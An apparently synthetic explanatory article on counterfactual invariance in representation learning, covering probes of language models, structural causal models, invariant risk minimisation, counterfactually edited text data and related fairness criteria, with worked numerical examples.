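# Counterfactual invariance in representation learning and its use for probing language models

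## Representations, probes and causal models

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how models turn raw inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into vectors of numbers they can use to make predictions. A classifier that uses these vectors can predict well by relying on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the data at hand without being a cause or a stable sign of it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the example of a vision system that normally recognises cows but may miss one on a beach, because its training photographs seldom showed cows on beaches. Relying on the background does not lower accuracy as long as new photographs resemble the training ones, so an accuracy score will not reveal the problem.

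A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find out what a model's internal vectors encode. If two grammatical properties usually occur together, a probe for one may score well by detecting the other, and a researcher who trusts the score may wrongly conclude that the model encodes the first.

These difficulties led to two lines of work. In the first, researchers try to learn representations that keep causal features and drop spurious ones. Since 2021 they have had a formal goal, counterfactual invariance, which requires that a prediction stay the same when an attribute changes and all else is held fixed. In the second, researchers use probes to find out what language models represent and which of those representations the models use. The two lines became connected in 2022, when researchers showed that probes also pick up correlated features.

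### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Almost all current models then process the vectors with a Transformer, a neural network with many layers in sequence. Within each layer, self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, weighting some tokens more heavily than others. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that when a model predicts a verb, for example, the verb's subject may receive a high weight even if it is far back in the sentence.

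Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write a language model's computation as a recursion. In slightly simpler notation, h₀ is the input and hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁) for each layer l from 1 to L, so each layer uses only the previous layer's output. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. The smaller version of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words, has 12 layers, and each representation is a list of 768 numbers. The model learns to compute these numbers during training. No engineer assigned them meanings, so finding out what they encode takes an experiment.

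Researchers usually test whether a model's representations encode a property by training a probe. For grammatical number, a researcher labels sentences as singular or plural, runs them through the model and saves the vector h from a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes the score w · h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. A positive score means "plural" and a negative one "singular". Training adjusts w and b so that the probe's answers match the labels as often as possible, and the researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training. High accuracy suggests that h encodes grammatical number along a single direction, that of w. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might memorise its training set instead of finding the property in h. However, Millière notes that a complex probe with proper controls may give a fuller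 estimate of how much information h holds.

### The boy with the keys

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to fill in the masked word. The verb must be singular ("locks") because its subject is "boy". The plural noun "keys" is closer to the verb but does not affect its form.

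Linguists call a noun like "keys" an attractor, and attractors mislead some models. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested an older type of network trained only to predict the next word. It chose the right verb form much less often than chance when there were four attractors between the subject and the verb. BERT later performed almost perfectly on the same task, and its accuracy did not noticeably decline as the number of attractors increased.

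High accuracy does not establish what a probe has found inside the model. Suppose the subject and the nearer noun have the same number in 90 per cent of the test sentences. A probe that detects only the number of the nearer noun will then identify the subject's number with 90 per cent accuracy. It fails on phrases such as "the boy with the keys", where the two numbers differ, but these make up only a tenth of the test. To guard against this, Canby and colleagues used a subset of sentences in which the two numbers vary independently to train the probes with which they check other methods.

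Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, generalize the distinction between the two nouns. Causal properties determine the correct answer to a task, while environmental properties help shape the input without determining the answer. Whether a property is causal or environmental depends on the task. The grammatical number of "orangutans" is causal when the task is to choose between "is" and "are", but environmental when the task is to name the category orangutans belong to, since "primate" is correct for one orangutan or many.

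### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

To state that "boy" determines the verb and "keys" does not is to make a causal claim, and a table of how often words occur together cannot express it. A structural causal model can. It consists of one equation per variable, each of the form

V := f(parents of V, U),

where the parents are the direct causes of V, and U is a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment from right to left, so nobody may turn the equation round and solve it for a cause. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph.

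For the example sentence, let C be the number of the subject, Z the number of the nearer noun, X the sentence and Y the correct verb form. Let S be some background circumstance, such as the topic of the text, that makes plurals more or less common throughout. A simple model reads:

- C := f₁(S, U₁)
- Z := f₂(S, U₂)
- X := f₃(C, Z, U₃)
- Y := f₄(C)

The equation for Y contains C but not Z. A plural noun next to the gap is still some evidence that the verb is plural, because S affects both nouns.

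An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. Under do(Z = singular), the nearer noun is singular whatever the topic, the arrow from S to Z disappears, and Y stays as it was. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) show how far the results of observing and intervening can differ. In their invented example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to those who show it. Among patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40 per cent would. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, and it appears to improve survival only because doctors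 mostly give it to resistant patients.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened, such as how a particular patient would have fared under the other treatment, all else being equal. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compute one from a model with two variables, A := U₁ and B := 3A + U₂, where both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe A = 2 and B = 6.5 and want to know what B would have been if A had been 1. The observation implies that U₂ = 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. Setting A to 1 and keeping this value of U₂ gives B = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. For a new case, the noise is unknown, so the intervention do(A = 1) gives only a distribution for B centred on 3.

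Average effects can therefore hide what happens to individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. Treatment 1 has no effect on the 40 per cent of patients who resist it and saves all the others. Treatment 2 kills the 20 per cent who are allergic to it and saves everyone else. Survival is 80 per cent with either treatment, so a trial that counts only survivors could not distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have survived untreated, whereas treatment 1 causes no such deaths.

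The same can happen with a language model. When the irrelevant noun "keys" is changed to "key", a model might switch its verb from "lock" to "locks" in half of all sentences and from "locks" to "lock" in the other half. The average effect on the verb is zero, so the model would meet a requirement on averages, but it would fail a requirement on each case because the verb depends on the noun in every sentence.

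In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges association, intervention and counterfactuals in a hierarchy, with counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Probe accuracy measures association, the lowest level. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if a probe can predict from h whether a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal.

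Counterfactual claims are strong but hard to support with evidence, because nobody can observe, for example, how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some critics call such claims unscientific for this reason. Anyone who wants a predictor to satisfy a counterfactual requirement must either supply a causal model or find consequences of the requirement that can be tested with ordinary data.

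### Association without causation

The most familiar source of spurious features is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. The association arises because wealthier and better educated people own more books, see dentists more often and know more about oral hygiene.

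Selecting a sample can create an association that does not exist in the population. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits applicants with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. If each ability occurs in half of applicants, independently of the other, then half of the academically able students are also good at sport. All of the other students are good at sport, since they could not have been admitted otherwise. Anyone who studies only the students will conclude that people with one ability are less likely to have the other.

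Admission here is a common effect of the two abilities, and an analyst with data on the whole population can create the same illusion by conditioning on such an effect. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives an example in which ear infections and throat infections occur independently, so the records of an entire town show no association between them. If the analyst compares only people who visited an ear, nose and throat clinic, patients without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection than patients with one, because they must have had some other reason to visit.

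Holding a confounder fixed weakens a misleading correlation, but holding a common effect fixed can create one. For example, the link between bookshelves and gums weakens among people of equal wealth and education, while a link between ears and throats appears when we compare only people who went to the clinic. An analyst who does not know the causal graph cannot tell from the correlation alone which variables to hold fixed.

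### Independence, information and projection

Two variables A and B are **independent** if P(A, B) = P(A)P(B) for all their values, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Two separate fair coins both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we glue them together with both heads facing up, that probability becomes 1/2, so the coins are dependent.

Two variables A and B are **conditionally independent** given S if P(A, B | S) = P(A | S)P(B | S) for every value of S. If wealth and education were the only link between bookshelves and gum disease, the two would be dependent in the population but independent among people with the same wealth and education. Testing for conditional independence takes a lot of data, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains, because the equation has to hold for each value of S separately. If S consists of ten yes-or-no variables, the dataset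 has to be split into 1,024 groups.

**Mutual information** measures how strongly two variables depend on each other:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent, and it reaches one bit when one fair coin always shows what the other shows. If singular and plural are equally common and two nouns agree in number nine times out of ten, their numbers share about 0.53 bits.

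**Orthogonal projection** onto a subspace sends a vector h to the nearest point in that subspace. If the columns of a matrix V have length one, are perpendicular to each other and span the subspace, the projection of h is VVᵀh. Projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (3, 4, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 5).

A researcher can erase a property from a representation h by subtracting the projection of h onto a linear probe's direction w. If w has length one, the new representation is h − (w · h)w. Its product with w is zero for every sentence, so the probe gives the same answer to all of them. The subtraction can also remove more than the researcher intended. For example, if w is (1, 0) and the model encodes the number of the nearer noun along (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction reduces that second direction to (0, 0.8).

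## 2016–2020: Looking for features that predict equally well everywhere

Correlations in one dataset do not show which features are causes, but data from several sources can help. In sentences like the one about the boy with the keys, the nearer noun might match the subject's number 90 per cent of the time in news articles but 70 per cent in novels. A classifier that relies on the nearer noun would do worse on the novels, while one that relies on the subject would do equally well on both. Researchers call such sources environments. They can be countries, hospitals, years or experimental conditions, as long as the same variables exist in each.

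### Invariance as a sign of causation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. If interventions change other variables but leave the equation for Y alone, the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same. In the linear case, this means that in every environment

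Y = a + γ · X_S + U,

where X_S is the vector of direct causes and the noise U is independent of X_S. The constant a, the coefficients γ and the distribution of U are the same everywhere, while the distribution of the causes may change in any way.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the candidate variables. A subset passes if a regression of Y on it has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments, apart from chance differences. The method returns only the variables that all passing subsets share. If only {X₁, X₃} and {X₁, X₄} pass, it returns X₁. The full set of direct causes should pass, so a variable in every passing subset must be a direct cause. If the environments hardly differ, many subsets pass and the method returns little or nothing, so it misses causes rather than naming false ones.

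Peters and colleagues applied the idea to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause. They did not need to know which variables each experiment disturbed, but they had to assume that nobody had intervened on the target gene. For the most part, they also assumed that no hidden variable affects the target.

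Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 20 variables have more than a million subsets. No known algorithm is fast in all cases, and one is unlikely to exist. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relationships.

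### One classifier for every environment

With images and text there is a more basic difficulty, because no single pixel or word position is a cause in its own right. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed to learn the features as well. In their method, known as IRM, a function Φ turns the input X into a representation h = Φ(X), and a classifier w predicts Y from h. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

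minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

Training a new classifier on h separately in each environment would therefore produce the same classifier every time. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the same sum without the condition.

A variant of an example from their paper has one cause and one effect of Y:

- X₁ := U₁
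- Y := X₁ + U₂
- X₂ := bY + U₃

All three noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength b is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y, with their mean squared errors, are:

| Features used | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ (error 1) | X₁ (error 1) |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂ (error 0.67) | 0.44X₂ (error 0.22) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (error 0.5) | 0.2X₁ + 0.4X₂ (error 0.2) |

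ERM on equal amounts of data from both gives 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂, with an average error of 0.4, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. In a new environment where b is −1, the error from X₁ alone is still 1, but the ERM predictor's error rises to 3.12, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero.

The IRM condition rules out X₂ alone and any representation that keeps both features, because the best weights differ between environments. It allows X₁, but it also allows the combination (X₂ − X₁)/2, whose best weight is 1 in both environments and whose average error is 1, the same as for X₁. Adding a third environment with b = 3 rules out this combination, because its best weight there is about 0.71. X₁ is then the only informative linear feature that the condition allows, up to scaling.

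The condition is hard to impose on a neural network, because checking it means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty in a version called IRMv1. They train a single function f and add to its error, for each environment, the squared derivative of Rₑ(w · f) with respect to the number w at w = 1. The penalty is zero if multiplying all of f's outputs by a number slightly different from 1 would not reduce the error in any environment. The ERM predictor above incurs a penalty, because multiplying its outputs by 1.25 in the first environment and by 0.89 in the second would reduce its error.

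"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so no classifier that used only the shapes could exceed 75 per cent accuracy. Each digit was also coloured red or green. Colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. ERM reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent in the test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8 and 66.9 per cent.

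The comparison favoured IRM in one respect, because the team chose the IRM network's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out. A real user would not have that information. With random settings instead, IRMv1 still usually beat ERM, but choosing among the networks by their training performance led to a poor one.

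### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM finds the right features if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, but the number their proof requires grows with the dimension of the data. They called this result pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments IRM needs in one natural model. Each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to it varies. If the environmental features have d dimensions and everything is linear, IRM recovers the invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some combination of environmental features has the same best weight in every environment,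 much like (X₂ − X₁)/2 above. A predictor that uses this combination satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it. More data from each environment would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to those of the training environments and behaves like the ERM predictor everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero because nearly all training inputs fall in the first region. On a test environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM for almost every input, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the environmental correlations are reversed there. The proof shows that such predictors exist and score almost perfectly on the IRMv1 objective, but it doesn't show whether training a real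 network would produce one.

Adding training environments does not fix every failure, as Kamath and colleagues showed with a task that has two binary features. One feature matches Y in 90 per cent of cases everywhere. The other matches it in 80 and 75 per cent of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10 per cent in the test environment. The full IRM condition gives a test loss of 0.18 and ERM gives 0.28, but the linear form of IRM on which IRMv1 is based gives 0.38. Its predictor is slightly too confident when the two features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The linear form checks only whether rescaling all the outputs would help, and in that check the two errors cancel out. The result stays the same even with any number of added environments in which the second feature matches Y more than 72 per cent of the time.

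Some replies defended IRM for particular kinds of data. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) found neither IRM nor ERM clearly better when only the distribution of the inputs changes. When the changes involve confounders or effects of the label, they proved for a class of polynomial models that IRM comes close to the desired predictor with finite data, while ERM stays biased with any amount of data. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) accepted that invariance alone is not enough for linear classification. They proved that also limiting how much information the representation carries fixes important failures in cases where the invariant features completely determine the label.

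Two of the critics later helped develop an alternative. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) look for features whose distribution is the same across environments. In a variant of the earlier model, the number of environments they need grows only with the logarithm of d. This result depends on the model, though. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching distributions can discard a genuine cause if that cause is more common in some environments than in others.

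IRM has brought less benefit on realistic data than on coloured digits. In a large comparison of methods on seven datasets, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods across all seven. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM gained little over ERM on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

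### Editing texts into counterfactual pairs

People can also break a spurious correlation directly by rewriting the data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

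An edited review keeps the genre, the plot and most of the wording of the original but has the opposite label. In the original reviews, words such as "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so they occur about equally often with both labels in the combined data and no longer help predict the label.

A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80 per cent accurate on other originals but only 51 per cent accurate on edited reviews, no better than guessing. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 83.7 and 87.3 per cent. BERT, which had already been trained on far more text, scored 87.4 per cent on originals and 82.2 per cent on edited reviews when trained on originals alone, and 88.5 and 95.1 per cent when trained on both. A fairer test uses reviews from other sources and compares models trained on the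 same number of examples, one with edited pairs and one with only unedited reviews. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1 per cent with edited pairs and 80.0 per cent without, and it also gained on Yelp reviews and tweets.

The same team edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, where the results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that the edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary examples, and made models worse on some deliberately difficult examples.

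### Why incomplete edits can hide causal features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a linear Gaussian model. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals Y times a constant, plus Gaussian noise. Robust features, which stand in for causal features, always keep the same relation to Y, while the relation between spurious features and Y may change at test time. An editor flips the label by shifting robust features to the values they would have under the opposite label. If editors shift all the robust features and nothing else, the spurious features become uncorrelated with Y in the combined original and edited data. Least-squares regression then gives them a weight of zero, as intended.

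Suppose there are two robust features, R₁ and R₂, and editors shift only R₁. R₂ keeps its value while the label flips, as a spurious feature does, so its correlation with Y in the combined data is also zero and the regression gives it no weight. These data therefore can't be used to distinguish a causal feature that editors left alone from a spurious one.

Whether the edits still help depends on how much of the robust signal they leave out. Suppose the robust and spurious features are equally informative in training, each set having a mean vector of length one, and the spurious ones are uninformative in the test. Let m be the share of the robust signal that editors change, measured by squared length. The mean squared gap between the model's output and the ideal robust model's is then (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)), compared with 1/6 for a model trained without edits. Editing a quarter of the signal gives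 a gap of 0.30, which is worse than not editing, while editing three quarters gives 0.07. The break-even point is m = 1/2. Joshi and He put it at about 0.77, but their proof omits the covariance between edited and unedited robust features.

A real example pairs the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" with a description of a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" creates a contradiction. A model trained only on the verb edits can learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers.

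To test this, the researchers sorted edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. After training on edits that only insert words, its accuracy was 79.3 per cent on new insertions but 55.0 per cent on edits that add or remove a negation. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 69.3 per cent on the negation edits. Training on broader types of edit generalised better to other types, and accuracy on a different inference dataset rose as the researchers included more types while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

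Edits can also strengthen existing shortcuts. In the original data, negation words in the second sentence were already associated with contradiction, and the association was stronger in the edited examples. On test examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data had 49.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.5 per cent for models trained on ordinary data.

### Data that most projects lack

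IRM needs environments in which the spurious correlation varies, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses when applying IRM to text. If cows stand on grass equally often in every country's photographs, grass will look like an invariant feature. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because the parts have the same distribution. Many datasets originally had natural environments, such as the different writers of handwritten digits, but their compilers shuffled the examples together.

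Edited pairs do not require environments, but people have to write them and think of enough different ways to change the label. Workers in the 2019 study spent about five minutes on each review, and the whole project cost $10,778 for a few thousand reviews and sentence pairs. Most text datasets have neither labelled environments nor edited pairs. For such datasets, researchers proposed a criterion in 2021 that uses data from a single environment.

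## 2021: Counterfactual invariance defined and tested on text classifiers

Developers often look for spurious features by editing an input and checking whether a model's output changes. For example, they might replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and expect a sentiment classifier to give the same answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls such a check an invariance test. In a sensitivity test, developers instead make the smallest edit that should flip the correct label, as the workers who reversed film reviews tried to do.

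Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition in 2021 of what it takes to pass every invariance test for an attribute. Let Z be the attribute, such as the cuisine, and let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor f **counterfactually invariant** to Z when its outputs satisfy

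f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z,

except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. The equation has to hold for each text, so a classifier violates it even if the changes in its output cancel out on average.

Only one version of each real review exists, because the reviewer wrote about one cuisine. A program can swap cuisine names, but it is hard to automatically change a text's sentiment and keep everything else the same. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived an observable signature, a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. Unlike invariant risk minimisation (IRM), their method needs data from only one environment. However, every training example needs a value for Z or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for sentiment.

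### Three parts of a text

A review's topic, tone, length and quality may all be related to Y and Z in different ways, and nobody could list every such feature. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the whole input by its causal links. In simplified notation, the parts are:

- X_Y, which Z does not affect, though it may have a causal link to Y
- X_Z, which Z may affect but which has no causal link to Y
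- X_YZ, which has causal links to both.

Suppose Y is whether readers vote a product review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. The review's topic may influence the votes without depending on sentiment, so it belongs to X_Y. Adjectives such as "great" and "awful" depend on sentiment but may have no effect on the votes, so they belong to X_Z. Enthusiastic reviewers may also write longer, more detailed reviews that readers find more helpful, so this extra detail belongs to X_YZ.

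The parts are functions of the text and need not correspond to separate words. Veitch and colleagues proved that if Z is discrete, there is a part X_Y such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X_Y alone. If X_Y is independent of Z, the output of every invariant predictor must also be independent of Z. Researchers can test whether a predictor's output is independent of Z without finding X_Y.

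### Texts that cause labels and labels that cause texts

The relation between X_Y and Z depends on whether the text causes the label. Predicting helpfulness votes is a causal task, because people read a review and then vote. Predicting a film's star rating from a viewer's review is anti-causal, because the viewer's opinion of the film shapes what they write. In the film example, Z could be the genre, so replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", known for romances, should not change the predicted rating.

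Y and Z can also be associated for reasons other than the text. A confounder may affect both. If book reviews tend to be positive and book buyers are more likely to vote reviews helpful, the type of product creates an association between sentiment and helpfulness. Selection can also create an association. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then have unusually high ratings. In either case, a classifier can use X_Z as a stand-in for Z, and so predict Y from words that have no causal link to Y.

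Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if, once X_Y and Z are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

Each signature follows from the causal graph. Effects of a common cause are associated unless an analyst holds that cause fixed, and wealth linked bookshelves to gum disease in this way. Holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes that is otherwise absent, as with ear and throat infections among clinic visitors.

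In the film example, the rating Y affects X_Y, and a confounder or a selection rule links the rating to the genre Z. Every open path from X_Y to Z therefore passes through Y, and holding Y fixed blocks it. Among four-star reviews, X_Y has the same distribution in every genre, so the output of an invariant predictor is independent of Z given Y. The output is usually not independent of Z overall, because some genres get better ratings than others.

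When Y is a helpfulness vote and there is a confounder, Y is a common effect of X_Y and the confounder. Conditioning on Y would link X_Y and Z, but without that conditioning Y creates no link, so f(X) is independent of Z. In a hypothetical example, half of all reviews are detailed, whatever the product, and half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and other reviews always negative, and readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A classifier that outputs 1 only for detailed reviews does so for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Among helpful reviews, however, it outputs 1 for all the negative ones but only half of the positive ones.

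With selection, the requirement for causal tasks changes from independence of Z to independence of Z given Y. The dataset contains only selected cases, so it holds fixed a common effect of Y and Z. This links X_Y to Z through Y, and holding Y fixed removes the link. There must be no confounder, because holding Y fixed would link X_Y to the confounder and so to Z. The association must also be purely spurious, because otherwise Y would be a common effect of X_Y and X_YZ, and holding Y fixed would link them. If a causal task has both confounding and selection, neither independence follows.

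| Task | Conditions | Observable signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding and selection allowed | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Causal | Confounding allowed, no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal | Selection allowed, no confounding, purely spurious association | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

Every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the independence condition for its task, but some predictors that satisfy the condition are not invariant. The condition constrains only the distribution of outputs, while invariance requires the output for each text to stay the same under the counterfactual change.

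### Counterfactual fairness and group fairness

Fairness researchers already used these conditions. If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, the subject of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). This criterion requires that a person would have received the same prediction with another value of Z. Suppose a test score follows the equation X := 5Z + U, where U is independent of Z. A predictor that uses only U = X − 5Z is counterfactually fair, because changing Z would change the score but not U.

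Independence between f(X) and Z is called demographic parity, which a lender satisfies by approving the same share of men and women. Independence given Y is called equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates for men and women who would repay, and equal rates for those who would not. The two requirements usually conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Veitch and colleagues showed that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on the causal structure. They suggested that this could guide the choice, but left open whether choosing this way would be ethically sound.

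Anthis and Veitch (2023) proved in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the converse also holds in some settings. They assume a purely spurious association and a faithful causal graph, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. Suppose race affects which crimes the police report but not who commits them. A predictor of reoffending is then counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. The equivalent condition is equalized odds when the attribute and the label both influence who enters the dataset, and calibration when the attribute and the input features do. Calibration requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rate in every group.

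To test this, they added a simulated protected attribute and biased labels to a dataset about incomes. A counterfactually fair predictor gave positive predictions to the two groups at rates only 0.05 percentage points apart. On the biased data, it was 77.0 per cent accurate, compared with 82.8 per cent for an ordinary predictor. On data without the bias, it was 82.0 per cent accurate, compared with 80.3 per cent for the ordinary predictor.

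*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent in general. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Anthis and Veitch exclude such models by assuming faithfulness, which the same data cannot confirm.

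It can also be unclear which counterfactual to consider. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant and ask what it would mean for him to have been White. He might have had White parents but grown up in the same neighbourhood, or his whole family history might have been different. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) avoids this problem by using risk invariance, a weaker requirement that only a predictor's average error stay the same across domains.

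### Penalties for the two kinds of dependence

To train a classifier with the right signature, Veitch and colleagues minimise

prediction error + λ · penalty,

where the number λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. If A and A′ are outputs drawn at random from one group, and B and B′ are outputs from another, the squared MMD is

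E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)],

where E denotes an average and k measures the similarity of two outputs. One choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which equals 1 for identical outputs and shrinks as they move apart. With this choice, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The marginal penalty is the MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of two such distances, one among examples with Y = 0 and one among examples with Y = 1. Training uses an estimate of the penalty from each small batch of examples. Other ways of enforcing independence could replace the MMD, but the choice between the marginal and conditional forms would still depend on the causal structure.

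A small anti-causal example shows what the wrong choice does. Suppose Y and Z are each 1 in half of all cases, but they are equal only 30 per cent of the time. An invariant predictor gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, whatever the values of Y and Z. It outputs 1 with these frequencies:

- when Z = 1: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 per cent
- when Z = 0: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent.

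With the similarity function above, the squared MMD is about 0.08, so the marginal penalty is positive even though the predictor is already invariant. The conditional penalty is zero because the predictor outputs 1 for 90 per cent of cases with Y = 1 and 10 per cent of cases with Y = 0, regardless of Z.

An invariant predictor could avoid the marginal penalty here only by outputting 1 equally often for both labels, which would make it useless. A predictor can also avoid the penalty by using Z. If it changes about a quarter of its zeros to ones when Z = 1, and a quarter of its ones to zeros when Z = 0, it outputs 1 half the time for each value of Z. Its accuracy drops to about 75 per cent, and its answers depend on the attribute it should ignore.

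### Guarantees for new domains

Veitch and colleagues proved that passing invariance tests helps a classifier on new data from a domain that is causally compatible with the training domain. They call two domains causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label proportions, and differ only in the distribution of a confounder or in the selection rule. For instance, books may be rare in the training reviews but common later, or a company may train a classifier on popular films and then apply it to all films.

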